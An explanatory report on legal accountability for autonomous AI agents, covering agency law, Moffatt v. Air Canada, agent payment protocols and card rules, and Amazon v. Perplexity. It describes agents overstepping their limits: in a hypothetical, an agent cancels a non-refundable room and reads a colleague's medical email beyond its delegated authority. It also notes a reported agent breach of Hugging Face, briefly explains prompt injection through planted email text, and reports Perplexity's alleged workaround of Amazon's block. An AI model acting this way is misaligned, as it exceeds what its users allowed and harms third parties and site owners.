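# Autonomous AI agents and accountability: acting across institutions and reaching sensitive data

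## What AI agents are and which legal categories they strain

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with limited human direction, using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment service. Agents book travel, write and run software, answer customers and search company files. To do this, they enter accounts and computer systems that belong to other people, often several in one task. The laws and internal rules on such access mostly assume a person, an employee or a passive tool, and an agent fits none of these categories well. Someone harmed by an agent may therefore struggle to find a person or organisation that must explain the harm, put it right or pay for it.

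The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and configures its tools and limits. The user is the person on whose behalf the agent carries out a task. The same person can be both operator and user. A host is an organisation whose website, account system or computers the agent enters.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes how the surrounding software turns that text into action. Before a request reaches the model, the software adds a hidden passage, the system prompt, which lists the available tools and the format for calling each one. If a user asks for the temperature in Atlanta, the model writes a short structured line naming the weather tool and the city. The software catches this line before the user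 sees it, queries the weather service and puts the result in its place.

An AI agent's model receives a goal, chooses a step, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes or stops to ask a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Some tool calls, such as a weather query, change nothing outside the program. Others make lasting changes there, such as paying for a ticket or deleting a file, which computer scientists call side effects.

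Suppose an employee tells her agent to rebook a trip to Denver because her client has moved their meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent searches her mailbox for the client's message, reads the new date, finds a seat on a Wednesday flight, charges the fare difference to the company card, changes the hotel and emails her the new itinerary. To carry out this one instruction, the agent may have made a dozen tool calls, each depending on the result of the previous one.

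A chatbot with no tools would have answered the same request with advice and left her to act on it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. A fixed script also acts, but a programmer has written out its calls in advance. If the airline has no Wednesday seat, the script stops with an error. An agent may try another airport or airline, although nobody planned for that. Desai and Riedl note that older software has a finite set of possible responses, even if that set is too large to test in full; a language model's set of responses has no such boundary.

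A single product can be both a chatbot and an agent. Staufer and colleagues, who documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, point out that one chat window may both answer questions and act on websites, so users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences. Their index includes only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls unaided, alter things on a computer, and work from vague instructions.

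Large companies have taken up agents faster than small ones. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. The 1,719 respondents were individuals answering about their own employers, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, warns against reading the survey as a count of firms.

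The best figures on how independently agents work come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and can observe their use. In Claude Code, its programming agent, the median stretch of work between human turns lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent work without approval of each action in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. The company also sampled nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. Of these, 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent is best read as an upper limit.

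### One trip, five institutions

The Denver rebooking touches at least five organisations. At each one the agent presents a credential, meaning a password, key or token that a computer system accepts as proof of a right to enter. A typical arrangement would look like this:

| Institution | What happens there | Credential | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's mail system | The agent finds the client's message and sends the itinerary | Access token that the employee granted when she set up the agent | Log of an application opening and sending messages in her account |
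| Airline | The agent changes the flight | Her frequent-flyer password | Change to the booking, under her name |
| Hotel | The agent cancels one reservation and makes another | Confirmation number and surname | Cancellation and new reservation |
| Card issuer | The issuer approves the charges | Company card number and security code | Amounts, merchants and times |
| Agent's developer | The model picks each step | The employer's account key | Text sent to the model and text it returned, for as long as the developer keeps them |

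Each of these records can be accurate and still omit most of what happened. Airline staff would see a change made from the employee's account, perhaps with no sign that software had made it. For 21 of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI was acting, and six agents presented themselves to websites as something close to an ordinary Chrome browser. The card issuer has the charges but not the instruction behind them. The developer has the text, though possibly in fragments. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot reliably connect separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, or tell whether a financial trade ordered by its model goes through.

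The employer, as operator, comes closest to seeing the whole chain, provided its software logs every step. But twelve of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit.

Now suppose the agent cancels a non-refundable $600 room and, while looking for the client's message, opens another about a colleague's medical leave. The employee had asked only for a change of dates, but the mailbox token let the agent read every message, and the hotel confirmation number let it cancel the booking. Nobody stole a password, and every credential worked as its issuer intended. The agent was able to take both actions, but they exceeded its delegated authority, which is what the user or operator has permitted it to do.

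An operator can narrow this gap. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, set by whether the user directs each step, approves some steps or only watches. Even a very capable agent can be required to ask before it cancels anything. Other institutions also impose limits, and Desai and Riedl think these provide much of the protection needed. They imagine an agent with no price ceiling that tries to buy a rare book listed at $24 million; the card issuer declines the payment because it exceeds the customer's credit limit. But a credit limit would not stop the agent from wasting $600, and it does not protect the colleague's medical details. The gap can also be far wider than in a travel booking, as when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

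### The categories the law offers

The word "agent" causes confusion because it had a legal meaning long before programmers adopted it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential statement of US common law, define agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal assents to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. Software is not a person and cannot consent, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, even if it does much the same work as a travel clerk.

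AI agents also fit poorly with the legal test for actual authority, under which an agent has authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes it. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning and picks a $150 courier over a $75 one. Nobody mentioned price, but the choice was probably within the assistant's authority, since a reasonable person could have made it. To apply that test to the cancelled hotel room, a court would need to decide what the software reasonably believed, and it is not obvious what evidence would show this.

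Apparent authority also protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act. A credential alone does not create it. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott recounts a case in which a man used an email address at the company Recovery Express to buy scrap railcars. His cheque for about $115,000 bounced, and the seller sued the company. The court held that giving someone an email address does not by itself authorise that person to make contracts, because otherwise even a night watchman with a company address could bind the firm.

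The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, even though they are not persons. If a company is liable for its staff's mistakes but not its software's, he reasons, it has an incentive to replace the staff. In practice, this view and the one that limits legal agency to persons may differ less than they seem to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that a model cannot consent, but still expects courts to hold the deployer bound because the deployer configured the system, gave it credentials and presented it to the public as its own.

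That result treats the agent as a tool, as does the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for US states. Its official commentary describes an "electronic agent" as a machine and the tool of the person using it. DeMott groups such programs with typewriters and fax machines, and thinks unanticipated malfunctions make no difference under agency law. For contracts, this can be harsher on the user than Schneier's approach, because it is hard to argue that a tool exceeded its authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals who want to escape liability commonly make that argument about agents. But the tool category presupposes an identifiable user. In the Denver case, the employee gave the instruction, the employer supplied the card and configured the agent, and the developer's model picked the reservation to cancel.

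Treating the agent as an employee would at least identify a responsible party, the employer, who is liable for torts (civil wrongs) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. That scope excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes, so the rule again depends on a state of mind. DeMott rejects the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on such a "frolic". Without that comparison the employer loses an excuse, but the victim may also lose vicarious liability, since that doctrine requires a wrong by an employee. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) likewise identifies a difficulty in holding a company's human founder vicariously liable for what autonomous agents do. The threat of dismissal, which helps employers discipline employees, also has no effect on software.

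If the agent is a product, attention shifts to its maker. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) lists the likely claims as defective design, inadequate safeguards and failure to warn. Product law works best when a product is more or less finished when it leaves its maker, and many agents are not. Staufer and colleagues describe the agents that businesses assemble on commercial platforms as joint products, in which neither the platform nor the customer fully controls or sees the other's contribution. A model that is safe with access to one calendar may not be safe after an employer connects it to a whole mailbox.

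The remaining category is the legal person, which includes companies as well as people. A legal person is assumed to be able to hold rights, owe duties and answer a claim. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *Agentic AI Part II* that AI agents cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) nevertheless gives two reasons for granting them some default status: an owner may plead that the agent's decision was neither controlled nor foreseeable, and some agents may have no identifiable human sponsor. But an agent with legal personhood and no assets could not pay the injured party.

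*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review, reports a compromise proposal to treat agents as "legal actors". Agents would have legal duties without becoming legal persons, and developers would build them to refuse illegal orders. The review also notes that this debate relies on the common law and leaves out much of the world's law.

### Three problems and four questions

The first problem is that one instruction can lead an agent to act across several organisations. Each has its own rules for access, and permission from one does not carry over to the next. An airline or hotel, for example, may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms with it.

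Access to sensitive data is a separate problem, even when the agent stays within the employer's systems. An agent with a narrow task often gets broad credentials, and whatever it reads may be sent to the developer as part of the text given to the model. Outsiders can also exploit this access through prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it, such as in an email to the employee, and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

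The third problem, weak accountability, breaks down into four questions.

Each step an agent takes can depend on a different party's permission. The employee asked for new dates, the employer allowed access to the mailbox, and the airline may or may not allow software to log in as a passenger.

The employee could have stopped the agent from cancelling the room if it had asked first or if she had been watching. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions than newcomers but interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent, and takes this as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible for programmers at a screen, but less so for someone who delegated her travel so she could do something else. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they examined; four others had none despite running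 autonomously.

Only one of the 30 agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its web requests, which lets a site confirm that they came from that product. Such a signature does not show which person gave the instruction, and this is even harder to establish when the agent's owner is unknown.

Since January 2026, PYMNTS reports, a Californian statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from blaming the system itself. Whether the employee, the employer or the developer must pay still depends on the rules of liability. Contracts can divide the $600 between the employer and its software supplier, but they do not bind the colleague whose medical leave the agent read about.

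## Agents that make promises and purchases: Air Canada and agent payments

Accountability is easiest to establish when a company uses software on its own website to deal with its own customers. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay for a wrong answer given by the chatbot on its website. As far as the record shows, the chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an agent. But any company that runs an agent might try the airline's defence that it was not responsible for what the software told people. Agents that buy things for a user raise a harder problem, because the mistake occurs on the customer's side and the seller may have done nothing wrong.

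### The bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces part of the reply, which stated that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which stated that passengers could not claim the reduced rate after travelling. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent in a screenshot of the conversation, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot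 had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle.

The tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean, in his words rather than the airline's, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called the submission remarkable. He reasoned that a chatbot is just part of a website and that a company is responsible for all the information on its site, whether it comes from a static page or a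 chatbot. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

Rivers awarded the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. He put this at $650.88 and added $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. (The decision contains two slips of addition, of $10 each. Its own figures give damages of $670.88.)

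The decision has less legal weight than its fame suggests. Small-claims rulings like this do not bind the courts, and Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and rather superficially analysed. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers worked from written submissions. Air Canada told Rivers nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the decision does not show whether a language model produced the answer. The airline also relied on its tariff, the standard terms of its tickets, but never produced the relevant part, and Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. A company that produced such a term might fare better, as might one with evidence of careful testing, since liability depended on a lack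 of reasonable care.

The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) sees *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with pre-programmed tools. The part of the decision most likely to last is its rejection of the defence that a company isn't responsible for its software, which a California statute, AB 316, now restricts. But a company can be liable for a misleading statement even if the statement isn't a binding promise. If the chatbot had been able to issue refunds or sell tickets, the tribunal might also have had to decide whether the chatbot's acts bound the airline in contract.

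### Contracts that nobody read

Legislators dealt with contracts between machines long before language models existed. Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the act, which Minnesota enacted as *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also contract with a human. In effect, people who start such a program give their assent in advance. The section leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so a contract formed this way may still contain unenforceable clauses.

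Under Section 10, someone who types "10" instead of "1" while buying tickets from an automated website can undo the purchase if the site gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The buyer must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return whatever arrived, and not have benefited from it. This protects people who make mistakes when dealing with someone else's software. When the buyer's own AI agent picks the wrong fare, Section 10 leaves the matter to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake, which seldom helps a buyer if the seller neither caused the error nor had reason to know of it.

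The Model Law on Automated Contracting from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) directly addresses unexpected actions. It is a template that has no force until a state enacts it. Article 5 resembles section 14. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to a person. The parties can agree on a procedure for this; otherwise, the action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose. Attribution cannot be denied solely because the outcome was unexpected. The official guide suggests identifying the user by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Someone who shops through a platform's agent may therefore count as the user even though the platform runs the software. The model law does not cover any claim that person has against the platform.

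Under an exception in Article 8, which states may leave out, a seller cannot rely on an automated action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, this. A booking of 4,000 hotel rooms for a family of four would probably meet both conditions. Buying an ordinary non-refundable ticket probably would not, because many people buy such tickets deliberately and the airline has no reason to suspect an error. That could change if the airline had a reliable record of what the buyer had asked for.

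### What a signed mandate proves

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an attempt to create such a record. Work on the specification now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. Altering a mandate after it is signed invalidates the signature.

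AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers both purchases that the user approves on the spot and purchases that an agent makes alone. To make a purchase alone, the agent first drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable sellers and items, and the payment mandate can limit the amount, payee, card and date. The trusted surface, a screen that does not depend on a language model, displays both mandates for the user to approve, for example with a fingerprint. The mandates are then signed with the user's own digital credential or by the company that provides the agent. If the company signs, the seller has to trust that it obtained the user's consent. Each open mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief without the matching private key cannot use it.

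The agent then fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed statement of the contents. The agent creates "closed" versions of the two mandates and ties them to that basket with a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. It signs them with its own key and sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks the limits and releases a payment token. The card network may also check the limits. The merchant receives the checkout mandate and confirms that the basket is the one it offered and meets the user's conditions. Finally, the merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket, and the merchant and processor issue signed receipts.

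To protect privacy, the merchant mainly sees the conditions on the goods, while the wallet and network see those on the payment. An investigator can later use the hash to match the two sets of conditions.

Now suppose a user asks for a refundable ticket to Denver for no more than $300, and the agent buys a non-refundable one for $290. The mandates could produce these results:

| Condition | Who checks it | Result |
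|---|---|---|
| Price of $300 or less | Wallet or card network | Passes at $290 |
| Approved airline | Airline, and wallet or network | Passes |
| Approved item | Airline | Passes if the mandate lists the flight but not the fare type |
| Refundable fare | Nobody, unless the mandate includes it | No check |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) described refundability as one of AP2's standard parameters, along with price limit and preferred merchant. But AP2 version 0.2 defines only two conditions for checkout mandates, the permitted merchants and the permitted items. An airline could give refundable fares their own item numbers, or the industry could define a refundability condition. A merchant whose software did not recognise the new condition would have to treat it as failed, and could bring the user back to approve the purchase in person. Both solutions work only if the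 agent includes the word "refundable" when it drafts the mandate. If it doesn't, the user has to notice the omission on the approval screen.

Valid mandates can therefore show that the user, or a provider vouching for the user, approved certain limits, that the holder of the agent's key made the purchase, and that the basket fell within those limits. They do not show what the user typed beforehand or why the agent chose that fare. TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, a vendor's newsletter, makes the same criticism of card-network records, which preserve the transaction but not the reasoning behind it. AP2's designers also assume that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection. They treat every model as a potential attacker and aim to cap the damage, here at $300. The specification explains how to verify mandates as evidence in a dispute, but not how to decide the dispute.

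### Who pays the $290

The mistake costs the user nothing if she takes the flight, but if her meeting falls through, she loses the $290 she could have recovered with a refundable ticket.

Her contract claim against the airline is weak because the airline sold the ticket it advertised. She could argue that "refundable" was an express limit on the agent's authority, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards how much authority the consumer gave the agent as a threshold question in such disputes. The airline would answer that it saw a valid payment and a mandate whose conditions the ticket met. Her argument is much stronger if the mandate contained a refundability condition, because the protocol then required the airline to check it.

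Her claim against the agent's provider depends first on the provider's terms of service. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide by a company that helps merchants fight payment disputes, summarises the terms for ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for some US subscribers in November 2026. Under these terms, OpenAI is not the seller and does not decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it to. Users must approve each purchase with a biometric check, and must approve it again if a key detail changes. The agent therefore can't buy anything unattended, although a hurried user could still approve the wrong fare. A negligence or product-liability claim might not be limited by the terms of service, but few people would bring one over $290.

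Most cardholders would call their bank instead and ask for a chargeback, in which the bank returns the money to the cardholder and tries to recover it from the merchant. The outcome depends on what the cardholder alleges. If she reports fraud, the merchant usually bears the loss on an online sale, unless authenticating the payment has shifted the loss to the bank. But fraud is a poor description, because she gave the agent permission to buy a ticket. If she accepts that the agent acted for her and objects to the result, the bank would probably treat the case as a complaint about the goods. Chargeflow's analysis suggests that the airline could then win by showing that the ticket matched both its listing and the mandate.

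Visa has put the responsibility on cardholders. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the release of Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. Chargeflow reports that the October edition of Visa's rules requires a registered agent provider to buy only within criteria set by the cardholder. It also reports that the rules hold the cardholder responsible for any action the provider takes, as if she had made the payment herself. If her criteria included "refundable", the provider broke the first rule, but she still pays under the second. Visa can disqualify the provider from its programme, but that does not return the $290. However, the rules include no procedure for disputes over agents' purchases, and Visa describes them as governing the financial institutions in its system. They would normally apply to a cardholder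 through her agreement with her bank, and they cannot override federal law.

American Express had announced a nearly opposite policy four days before Visa's release. According to PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers’ AI Agents*, the company will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, provided the customer authorised the agent and the agent sent American Express her authenticated purchase intent. The $290 ticket looks like the kind of error the policy is meant to cover. But if the agent dropped "refundable" before sending her intent, the company's record would show a purchase that matched the request. The protection was a promise about future purchases, and when it was announced, American Express' *The next generation of commerce* still listed the specification for registering agents as under development. Demand was also small. Luke Gebb,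 an American Express executive, told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about agent purchases as transactions.

Federal rules on unauthorised payments probably do not help the user either. Regulation Z limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but it defines unauthorised use as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, generally does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it access to the account. Chargeflow notes that regulators have not applied either definition to AI agents. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the user in effect used her own card, and if it treats the agent like a human one, she gave it at least apparent authority when she gave it the card. She would have a better case if a fraudulent website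 had hijacked the agent through prompt injection, because a criminal would then have directed the payment. But Visa's rule, read literally, makes her responsible for that purchase too.

The user will therefore probably bear the loss on the ticket unless a promise like American Express's applies. Merchants still consider themselves exposed because they lose many disputes in which they cannot disprove the customer's claim. An agent's purchase leaves little of their usual evidence, since the internet address and device data may belong to the agent's platform and there may be no browsing history to suggest a deliberate choice. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes a partial remedy, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. It uses signed data to show the merchant that the network has approved the agent and to link the agent to a customer profile. This data does not by itself shift the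 loss away from the merchant.

Disputes also count against merchants when nobody has cheated. In the US and several other regions, Visa monitors merchants whose fraud reports and disputes number at least 1,500 a month and reach 1.5 per cent of online card sales. In one of Chargeflow's hypothetical scenarios, agents place a fifth of a shop's orders and customers dispute 6 per cent of those, compared with 0.6 per cent of the rest. With 100,000 orders a month, that makes 1,680 disputes, enough to cross both thresholds if all of them count. The payment processor Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of losses among merchants, banks and agent platforms as largely unresolved when a dispute goes beyond plain fraud. A merchant facing this risk may prefer to keep agents off its website, and Amazon has gone to court to assert that right against Perplexity.

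## Amazon v. Perplexity: when the user permits an agent and the website refuses it

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in July 2025. Comet includes an AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop on websites where the user has an account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of its store, and sued when Perplexity continued. Customers had let the agent into their accounts, but those accounts are held on Amazon's computers. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled for Perplexity without deciding whether the customer's permission is enough.

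### What Comet did on Amazon

A customer logged in to Amazon might ask the Assistant to buy a pack of batteries. As Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the appeals court's opinion, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. The browser carries these out on the customer's computer, in the customer's logged-in session. Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly. Perplexity said that passwords stay on the user's device, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). But a screenshot of an account page can contain private information, such as past orders.

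Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a short text that indicates which browser it is. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, which Amazon called a disguise. The string alone is weak evidence of deceit. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical analysis from Educated Guesswork, points out that websites often withhold features from browsers they do not recognise. Two other browsers, Vivaldi and Brave, also use Chrome's string much of the time.

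The events of August 2025 are more damaging to Perplexity. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which summarises Amazon's complaint, Amazon first objected to Comet on 4 August. Its engineers studied network traffic to find features that identified Comet, and on 19 August they blocked it from customers' accounts. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version designed to get past the block. Smith notes that the companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after the block.

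In November 2024, Perplexity was buying goods on Amazon for its subscribers through a few Prime accounts that it managed itself. Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity had agreed to stop and to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached terms. In the letter, dated Friday 31 October 2025, Kaba demanded that Comet's agent identify itself and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about agents, and gave Perplexity until Monday afternoon to agree.

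Amazon sued on 4 November. It asked the court to ban the agent, order Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained, and award damages. Amazon put its losses at well over $260,000. Smith's opinion mentions no customer who lost money or data because of Comet's use on Amazon.

### What "without authorization" means

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. The relevant provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or exceeds authorised access, and so obtains information. A company can sue if it lost at least $5,000 within a year, and Amazon counted the hours its staff spent detecting and blocking Comet toward that amount. The same words define a crime, so a court that read them broadly in a dispute between two companies would widen the criminal law too.

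The Act does not define "without authorization". Someone who guesses a stranger's password clearly lacks authorization. An agent with a customer's valid password is harder to classify, because the customer has allowed the access but the owner of the computer has refused it.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a similar conflict in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, it had promotional messages sent to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet addresses, but Power worked around the block. The court held that the users' consent might have been enough at first, but not after Facebook had refused. It compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit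 box and brings a shotgun to the bank. If the bank bans him for it, the friend's permission does not entitle him to return. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use alone does not violate the CFAA.

This precedent favours Amazon. The customer's password gives the agent access to the account, but Amazon had barred the agent from its website, first with a technical block and then with a letter. Kaba quoted the court's warning that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse once a website has withdrawn permission.

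*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) helps Perplexity, but only for part of a shopping trip. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and Privacy Liability* (2026) summarises the Ninth Circuit's conclusion that collecting data from pages anyone can open is not access "without authorization". By that reasoning, an agent could compare prices on Amazon's public product pages even after Amazon had refused it, but it would lose this protection when it reached the order history or saved payment card, which are behind a password. Despite the CFAA ruling, hiQ accepted a judgment against it later in 2022, after the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

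In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorised access when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. A person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but the officer had misused a part he was entitled to enter. The Court compared the test to asking whether a gate is up or down.

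Both companies can use the gate metaphor from *Van Buren*. Perplexity can argue that every gate is up because the customer may open every page the Assistant opens. Amazon can answer that the gates are up for the customer but down for the agent. *Van Buren* does not settle whether a borrowed password gives the same access rights, because the officer used his own. The Court also left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier or can be a rule in a contract.

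### The injunction and the appeal

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco followed *Power Ventures*. On 9 March 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until the case is decided, although she had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. According to Mondaq, she barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the lawyer Kieran McCarthy, who called her short order a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. The order never took effect, as the Ninth Circuit had put it on hold by 17 March, Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity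 AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

When the appeals court heard the case in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which it then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. On 4 August he and his two colleagues chose a different analogy, holding that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all, and cancelled the injunction.

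Smith reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation, and the Assistant is neither. In *Van Buren*, access meant entering a computer system. The user entered Amazon's servers, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity did not enter them by receiving screenshots and sending instructions to the Assistant. Smith added that courts must read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly, and that under Amazon's interpretation customers might face prosecution for helping Perplexity enter its servers. Amazon's claim under a similar California statute failed for the same reason.

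He set *Power Ventures* aside because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it. The case's holding on authorisation therefore still stands as precedent in the western states. Under that holding, users' consent is no defence if a company does enter a host's computers after the host has refused it.

The legal risk therefore depends heavily on how an agent is built. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises makers to avoid connecting directly from their own servers to the site. An agent that runs its browser in its maker's data centre would carry more legal risk than Comet, even if the customer typed the same request and received the same product.

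Educated Guesswork argues that this line is hard to defend technically. Amazon's lawyer had told the judges that if someone cut the link to Perplexity, the shopping would stop, so the user could not be the only one accessing the site. The blog replies that Perplexity could install a smaller model on the user's computer, and Amazon would object just as much. But it also warns against inferring too much from where the traffic starts, because a company could send its own commands through a customer's browser, including ones the customer never asked for. Smith left such a case open, declining to decide whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's servers itself. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) also suggests that courts may treat more autonomous agents differently.

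On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit denied Amazon's request to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by data from its own servers. If the disputed statement concerns how the Assistant is controlled, the accusation could reopen the question of access. The amended complaint is the latest step reported in the press, so the case was probably still pending in December 2026, with no injunction against Comet.

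Smith had noted that Amazon remained free to regulate access through its terms of service, but those terms are for its users. To win damages from Perplexity under them, Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity had accepted the terms itself or had wrongfully induced customers to break them. Otherwise, only the customer is in breach. Amazon could close the customer's account, but suing customers one by one would be expensive and unpopular.

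### The case for the user's choice

Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. In court, the company compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has entered Amazon's computers. Amazon replied that Safari, unlike the Assistant, does not decide where to click next.

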